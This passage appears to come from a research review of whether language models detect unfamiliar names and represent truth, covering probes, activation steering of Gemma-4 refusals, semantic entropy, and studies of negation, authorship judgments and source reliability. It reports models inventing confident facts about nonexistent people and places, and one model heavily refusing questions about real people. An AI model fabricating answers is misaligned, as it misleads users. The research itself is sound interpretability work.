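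The signal seems to depend more on the name than on the question around it. A probe trained on questions in Polish worked almost as well when the same names appeared in English questions. On names it had not seen, the probe worked about as well for Bielik but less well for Gemma-4.

Some of what the probes detect may be whether a name looks natural. Given one real name and one invented name, a classifier using only the letters could tell which was real 79% of the time. The probes reached 86% to 93% on the largest model in each family, so they detect something beyond spelling, but a language model could still partly mistake an ordinary-looking name for one it has encountered.

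### From familiarity to refusal

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the largest models that ever declined to answer. To test whether familiarity affected its refusals, Brzezinka used 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He averaged the model's activations for the well-known athletes and subtracted the average for the other two groups. This gave him a direction he could add to one layer as the model wrote.

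Adding this direction lowered refusals on the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Subtracting the direction raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal, and strong ones turned the text into nonsense, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

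The evidence comes from one model and a small set of athletes, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to find it. The direction may reflect whether names are real or how they are spelled, as well as familiarity. Because he changed the activations at every token, the experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that Gemma-4 normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. When he left the model unchanged, the well-known athletes it refused to answer about were mostly those with lower familiarity scores, which suggests that it uses the signal to some extent. Among obscure and invented athletes, the scores hardly predicted refusals.

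Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers and never refused, even though probes could detect familiarity in all of them. A model can therefore have a familiarity signal without using it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in a panel of models asked about people. Refusals were common for groups of people with low recognition and rare for groups with high recognition, but some models never refused and wrote a confident biography of anyone they were asked about.

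A refusal doesn't show that the name was unfamiliar to the model, because caution can also depend on the type of subject. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training may have made GPT-5.4 cautious about people.

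A model can also fail to detect that a name is unfamiliar. Giordano and Razniewski asked for facts about 100 things that don't exist, again telling the models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek listed an average of 45 facts for each subject it answered on. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up personal names.

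Familiar parts might cause some of these errors, as they did with "tablecillin". The non-existent things included "U-Bahn Dresden" and "International Airport of Andorra", which combine a real place with an ordinary kind of facility. Comparing such names with wholly invented ones like "Valdora Strait" would show how much the familiar parts matter.

### Checking before or after the answer

A developer whose model rarely refuses could add a probe that uses the model's activations to detect unfamiliar names and sends them to a search engine. Or the developer could let the model answer, then check for signs that the answer is unreliable. One check, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If five answers give five different professions for the same person, the model is probably guessing.

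Brzezinka compared how well the two checks tell invented names from real ones, and wrong answers about real names from right ones. Each figure in the table is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair, a check gives the higher warning score to the invented name or the wrong answer. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Invented names: probe | Invented names: five answers | Wrong answers: probe | Wrong answers: five answers |
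|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

The probe detected invented names better than sampling five answers did in every model. Sampling was more consistent at detecting wrong answers, though it wasn't better in every model. Qwen3's high score of 0.914 is uncertain because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real names. Gemma-4's score of 0.409 is misleading because the model judge usually counted a refusal as a correct answer. Gemma-4 refused mainly on unfamiliar names, so the probe appeared to warn about correct answers.

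The same problem affects a comparison of how useful the checks would be in practice. A developer could use either check to let the model answer only the questions rated safest. Averaged over all possible cut-offs and the four models, 79.7% of the answers given were wrong with the probe and 70.8% with five answers. Without Gemma-4, the figures are nearly the same, at 82.5% and 81.7%. Neither check would make these models reliable on such questions.

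The probe takes less compute than semantic entropy because it needs only one pass through the question and can be used before the model writes anything. Semantic entropy needs five complete answers and another model to group them. It can also miss an error that the model repeats every time, such as one caused by a popular name.

### Knowing the name but not the fact

Both of Brzezinka's tasks used only questions about who or what something was. Recognising the name in such a question is close to being able to answer it. Most users ask for something more specific, and a model can be very familiar with a name without being able to supply the fact they want.

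When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's did. These features inhibited the default refusal, and the model then had to produce a title. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features made the model refuse, which supports this explanation. Familiarity may have contributed to the error first by making the model answer and then by making a famous paper a likely choice.

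Answering whenever a name is familiar can work well until the questions change. Suppose a model follows this rule and knows 95% of the common facts about familiar names but only 30% of the rare ones. If nine questions in ten ask for common facts, it is right 88.5% of the time. If half ask for rare facts, it is right 62.5% of the time, although the names are just as familiar. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the model should decline the questions about rare facts, because answering them loses an average of 1.8 points per question.

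By the stricter definition of adaptive use, a model should give a familiar name less weight when the question asks for a rare fact. Some models may have a signal that could help. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that tended to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model hadn't refused. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature could be used to tell which was which 73% of the time. It also responded to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. But a model with this signal can still answer wrongly, as Gemma did in that test.

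A direct test would keep the names the same and vary the facts. Researchers could ask a model which country Lima is in and who the city's mayor was in a particular year, then repeat this for many familiar names. They would first need to establish which facts the model could recall. If the model declined to answer equally rarely whether or not it knew the fact, it would be treating recognition of the name as knowledge of the answer.

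## Whether models represent truth apart from wording, and use it

Recognising a name isn't enough for a model to judge whether a statement containing it is true. "Osorno is in Chile" and "Osorno is in Peru" mention the same city, so the known-entity features in Gemma 2 would do little to distinguish them. To answer correctly, a model must represent the two statements differently, and that difference must affect its answer.

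If a model rejects a true statement because of its wording, it might represent truth only when a sentence resembles its training text, or it might represent truth well but base its answer on something else. A better prompt or a little extra training may be enough to fix the second problem, but is less likely to fix the first, because the model lacks the information it needs.

### Truth under unusual wording

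In 2025, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still represent truth when the wording changes. They took simple true and false statements, as well as questions paired with right or wrong answers, and altered them in five ways:

- They added one to five typos.
- They inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25 characters, or as often as every five.
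- They inverted the word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have".
- They negated the statement, which also reverses whether it is true.
- They translated it into French or Spanish by machine.

They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered version was. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they checked this measure against how often short word sequences from the statements appear in that data. Versions with more common sequences tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

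They then tried to separate true statements from false ones with three methods. Two were probes on the activations at the statement's last token, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. P(True) therefore measures the model's answer, whereas the probes measure what someone could work out from its activations.

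Earlier researchers often trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on different ones. If the probe failed, it might only have learned too narrow a rule. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so it could learn to use whatever information remained.

Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on the unaltered simple statements, and the scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope for each collection, and a more negative slope means a steeper fall.

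| Collection | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple statements) | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (questions needing some reasoning) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The slopes are hard to interpret on their own. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. If the slopes instead measure the change in score per unit of perplexity, they also depend on how widely a model's perplexities vary. Suppose two models' scores both fall from 0.95 to 0.75, but perplexity rises from 10 to 30 for one model and from 10 to 60 for the other. The first model's slope is 2.5 times as steep, although both scores fell by the same amount.

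This makes it risky to compare models by their slopes. With the neural-network probe on simple statements, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope (−1.53) and Gemma 3 4B the flattest (−0.07). With P(True), however, the 70B model's slope was flatter than the 8B model's. The decline was common, but several of Gemma's slopes on other collections were close to zero or positive.

When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form, the methods started with higher scores, but their scores fell at least as quickly as on the full set.

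### Whether more training text helps

Haller and colleagues did not find that a model's representation of truth holds up better on subjects that the training data covers well, as would be expected if more text made its knowledge more robust. High-school US history had a low average perplexity of 6.3, which suggests good coverage, but a steep slope of −1.80. Electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. They conclude that adding more training text may not be enough to make knowledge robust.

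These two subjects also differ in other ways. The probe's score started at 0.64 for electrical engineering, so it had little room to fall before reaching 0.5, and at 0.81 for US history. The history items were more than ten times as long, so their low perplexity may reflect length as well as coverage.

Anatomy and US foreign policy are a fairer comparison, with starting scores of 0.84 and 0.85 and items of similar length. Anatomy had the lower perplexity (10.1 against 14.1) but the steeper slope (−1.01 against −0.61). This pair gives no sign that better coverage helps, though one pair isn't enough to decide the question, particularly when the slopes are hard to interpret.

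### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

A typo can turn "Lima" into "Lime", and five typos in a short sentence about an obscure city could make the city impossible to identify. Inserting a punctuation mark every five characters breaks up most words. If people couldn't work out what such a sentence means either, a model's failure to represent its truth would be weak evidence of how robustly the model had learned the fact.

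Haller and colleagues accept that some of their alterations are unnatural. They would have preferred to rewrite the statements in rare but natural forms, but doing this automatically while preserving the meaning is hard. Asking people to judge the altered statements would show how much of the original meaning they keep.

Inverting the word order is a better test than adding typos because it leaves the words intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, it still made simple true and false statements harder to separate, roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translating the statements into French and Spanish also made them harder to separate, but with no measurable rise in perplexity, so perplexity can't explain the whole loss. The translation program may have changed some of the facts, or the model may represent facts less clearly in those languages.

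The information may also have moved to another layer or token position. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for the original statements and used it for every altered version, always at the last token. An inverted sentence ends on a different word, and a model might work out elsewhere whether it is true. Choosing the layer and position separately for each version would help show whether the information had disappeared.

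Negation had a different effect from the other alterations. It barely changed the perplexity of the simple statements, and both probes still separated true from false as well as before, but the answers, as measured by P(True), became less accurate.

### Two steps from text to answer

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this kind of gap using psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a person's judgment can be poor because the available cues have low validity or because the person gives valid cues the wrong weight. Researchers can only infer those weights from people's judgments, but they can look inside a language model.

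Laubrock therefore divides a model's judgment into two steps, which he calls encoding and readout. In encoding, cues in the text shape the model's internal representation. In readout, that representation produces an answer. He measured encoding with probes and readout with the relative probability of the two possible answers.

One of his tests used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (true) and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" (false). He tested six open base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. In every model, a probe ranked true statements above false ones more than 99.8% of the time. The table shows his scores for the models' answers, converted to the same measure.

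| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | over 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | over 99% |
| OLMo 3 7B | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | over 99% | over 99% |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" to almost everything. Apertus scored 27% because it gave "True" a relatively higher probability when the statement was false. Its general leaning towards "False" can't explain the score alone, since that affects all statements alike and leaves their ranking unchanged. The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because those models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

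Post-training made much less difference on affirmative statements about varied facts. OLMo 2's base model ranked these correctly 90% of the time, close to its probe's 94%, and post-training raised the model's figure by less than one percentage point. Laubrock concludes that post-training improved answers that fell short of what the model represented, but didn't help where the model lacked the knowledge.

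### What a probe for negated statements may detect

A probe could be nearly perfect even if the model hasn't taken the word "not" into account. In a set made up only of negated statements, every statement that pairs a city with its own country is false. The probe could therefore detect that Bokaro and India go together and learn to label such pairs false. This association is close to familiarity, because text mentions a city with its own country far more often than with other countries.

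Another of Laubrock's tests suggests that this is what some of the probes detected. He trained a probe on plain statements, which are true when the city and country go together, and applied it to negated statements. It ranked true statements above false ones only 18% of the time in OLMo 2's base model and 16% in Apertus's, as we would expect if it ignored "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the figures rose to 69% and 98%.

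The base models may therefore have represented which cities and countries belong together without representing whether the negated statement was true. If so, the failure was partly in encoding. The same doubt applies to the negation result of Haller and colleagues, because they also trained new probes on negated statements. Training a probe on a mix of plain and negated statements would be a stronger test, because the association between city and country would no longer indicate which statements were true.

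Laubrock also traced the improvement by copying internal states from a fine-tuned model into its base version. In OLMo 2, copying only the states at the statement's tokens at layer 12 of 32 gave the base model 82% of the improvement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whatever the question.

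In Apertus, the states at the statement's tokens produced at most 23% of the improvement, while the states at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced 96% by layer 10. In the two Gemma models, the states at the statement's tokens produced at most 19% and 45%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the same judgment at different points in different models.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

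Haller and colleagues attribute models' errors to fragile representations, while Laubrock attributes them more to readout. But Haller and colleagues tested changes such as typos and inverted word order, while Laubrock tested negation. Negated sentences are ordinary English, so good results on them can't show that a representation would survive the other changes. Each paper could be right about the text it used.

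The two studies also took activations at different points. Haller and colleagues took them at the end of a bare statement, while Laubrock took them at the end of a prompt that asked whether the statement was true. That prompt called for a judgment of truth and gave the model more tokens in which to compute it.

The two studies' results for answers to negated statements are harder to reconcile. In Haller and colleagues' tests, P(True) got worse on negated statements for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already had post-training, whereas all of Laubrock's post-trained models ranked them almost perfectly. Laubrock used only statements about cities, while Haller and colleagues used a program to negate statements on six topics. Haller and colleagues' prompt also included six solved examples, which may have affected the answers. Running both prompts on the same models and statements would show which difference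 matters.

### Which cues to authorship the answers followed

Laubrock's main experiment asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The text itself contains the evidence, so a model doesn't need to remember any facts. Probes typically ranked AI texts as more AI-like than human ones 83% of the time for short chat messages, 97% for segments of newspaper articles and over 99% for summaries of textbook chapters. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well or better, so valid cues were easy to find on the surface of the text.

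The models made little use of these cues in their answers, many of which were close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered performance in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop would take a model from 50% to about 40%, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three versions of the prompt.

To find out what the answers depended on, Laubrock compared them with 34 properties of the chat messages. Most of the post-trained models he analysed treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs that AI had written a message. But the AI messages in this collection were heavier on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones, so these models weighted many cues in the wrong direction. Qwen3 already did so before post-training.

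A cue can also be valid for one kind of text and misleading for another. Laubrock compared random pairs of human and AI texts on a measure of formality. The AI text was more formal 70% of the time for textbook summaries, but only 40% of the time for chats and 39% for newspaper segments. A judge that always picked the more formal text as the AI one would do better than chance on the summaries and worse than chance on the chats and newspaper segments.

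He then tested whether training could change which cues the model's answers followed. He fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news text, with those judgments labeled either correctly or at random. The table shows how often each version ranked an AI text as more AI-like than a human one.

| Texts | Trained with correct labels | Trained with random labels |
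|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | over 99% | 54% |
| Newspaper segments | 94% | 48% |
| Textbook summaries | 84% | 51% |
| Short chats | 34% | 44% |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of the newspaper segments and the summaries but worsened their judgments of the chats. The differences between human and AI news texts partly reverse in chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model ranked the chats correctly only 38% of the time, and its scores correlated 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. After this fine-tuning, a probe trained on the chats still ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. The models therefore represented enough information to judge the chats, but their answers relied on cues that had worked for news.

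This resembles the earlier example of a model that keeps favouring popular answers when a quiz switches to less popular ones. Examples in the prompt only partly corrected the reliance. Including 16 labelled texts of the right kind reliably improved answers in 8 of 11 tests on chats and 4 of 6 on summaries, but post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

Laubrock suggests that post-training helps with a judgment when the data contains valid examples of it. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes 2,685 requests to judge whether statements are true, but he found none that asked who wrote a text. But his own fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the official model's decline, so the cause of that decline remains uncertain.

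### How much weight a stated fact gets

A prompt can also give the model a useful cue outright. In the authorship experiment, Laubrock told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of the right amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of this increase came from the post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general, and the size of the shift also depended on how the prompt worded the information. Still, most of these models went from giving the stated share too little weight to giving it too much.

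### Recognising a reliable source and following it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) directly measured whether models use a cue that they can identify in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which location had more support. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

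If past accuracy is a fair guide, the better source's report makes its location seven times as likely as the other location. The weaker source has been right only half the time, so its report gives no evidence either way. The better source's location therefore has a probability of 7/8, or about 88%, and swapping the two sources' records should reverse the model's choice every time.

The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. An effect of 100 points means the choice always followed the better record, and zero means swapping the records made no difference on average.

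| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source but did not change its choice when the records changed, whereas GPT-6 Sol always changed its choice. Failure to identify the more reliable source can't explain this difference.

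The comparison doesn't separate differences between the models from differences in their settings, because the Qwen models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models ran on their providers' settings. GPT-6 Sol may have been able to reason before answering, which Qwen3.8-27B could not do. The prompts also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. A model that kept to this record whenever later reports disagreed would show no effect of the swap, and that wouldn't be an unreasonable response to two unreliable reports.

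Models also differed in how they used other cues. Qwen3.5-27B's choice changed by only 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same evidence, and by a further 58.7 points when that speaker had separate evidence. It therefore discounted copied reports much better than the small judges that Metales and colleagues tested, although these scenarios state where each report came from. But its choice also shifted by 43.7 points towards whichever report came later in the prompt, even though the order of the reports has no bearing on where the binder is.

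### Making models use what they recognise

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models, not including Qwen3.8-27B, use the sources' records. One version of the prompt restated the relevant facts just before the question. Another presented the same facts as a structured list. A third added to that list an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. As a control, they added irrelevant text of similar length to the list. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of swapping the records across all 500 scenarios.

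| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured list | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| List with rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both 27B models give more weight to reliability, even though it added no information. It also put the facts closer to the question, which the irrelevant text did not do, so position may explain some of the gain. Structuring the facts made no clear further difference. The rule had the largest effect, which suggests that these models could use the sources' records but often didn't without being told that the records mattered.

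The 9B model still ignored the records under every version, but it did respond to another part of the rule: its preference for independent evidence rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. All three models chose correctly every time, with every prompt, when a trusted record settled the question, so a test with a clear answer would not have shown these differences.

This experiment tested cues about sources and did not vary how fluent or common the competing answers were. It shows that a model can identify a cue without using it, but not that this also happens when the cue competes with fluency. The rule also mainly required models to use evidence they had neglected, whereas correcting a preference for familiar text means giving less weight to something they already use. Schuster and colleagues found that instructions had limited success in doing this for repeated claims, and Zhou and colleagues found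 the same for answers in English.
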